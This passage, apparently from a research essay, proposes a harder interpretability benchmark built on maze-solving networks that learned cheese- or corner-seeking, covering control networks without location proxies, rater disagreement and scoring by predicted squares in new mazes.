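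A harder version would ask investigators to answer in their own words and would include other kinds of network. Some could be trained with cheese anywhere in the maze, so they would have no location proxy. Others could be trained with cheese only in dead ends, or only near the centre. The first group would show how often investigators report a location proxy that isn't there.

Free answers are hard to mark fairly. Hilton and colleagues had two researchers independently rate how interpretable their networks' features were, and for one network, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly infer this from the value estimates. The organiser could avoid arguments over wording by asking each group to mark the square where the mouse will settle in each of twenty new mazes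 without cheese. "Go to the corner" and "go up and right" would earn different scores wherever they predict different squares, and a maze like seed 0 would lower the score of anyone who had assumed the corner.

The organiser would also need investigators who have never heard of the network's cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. This would rule out many interpretability researchers and possibly AI investigators, whose training data may have included the maze papers.
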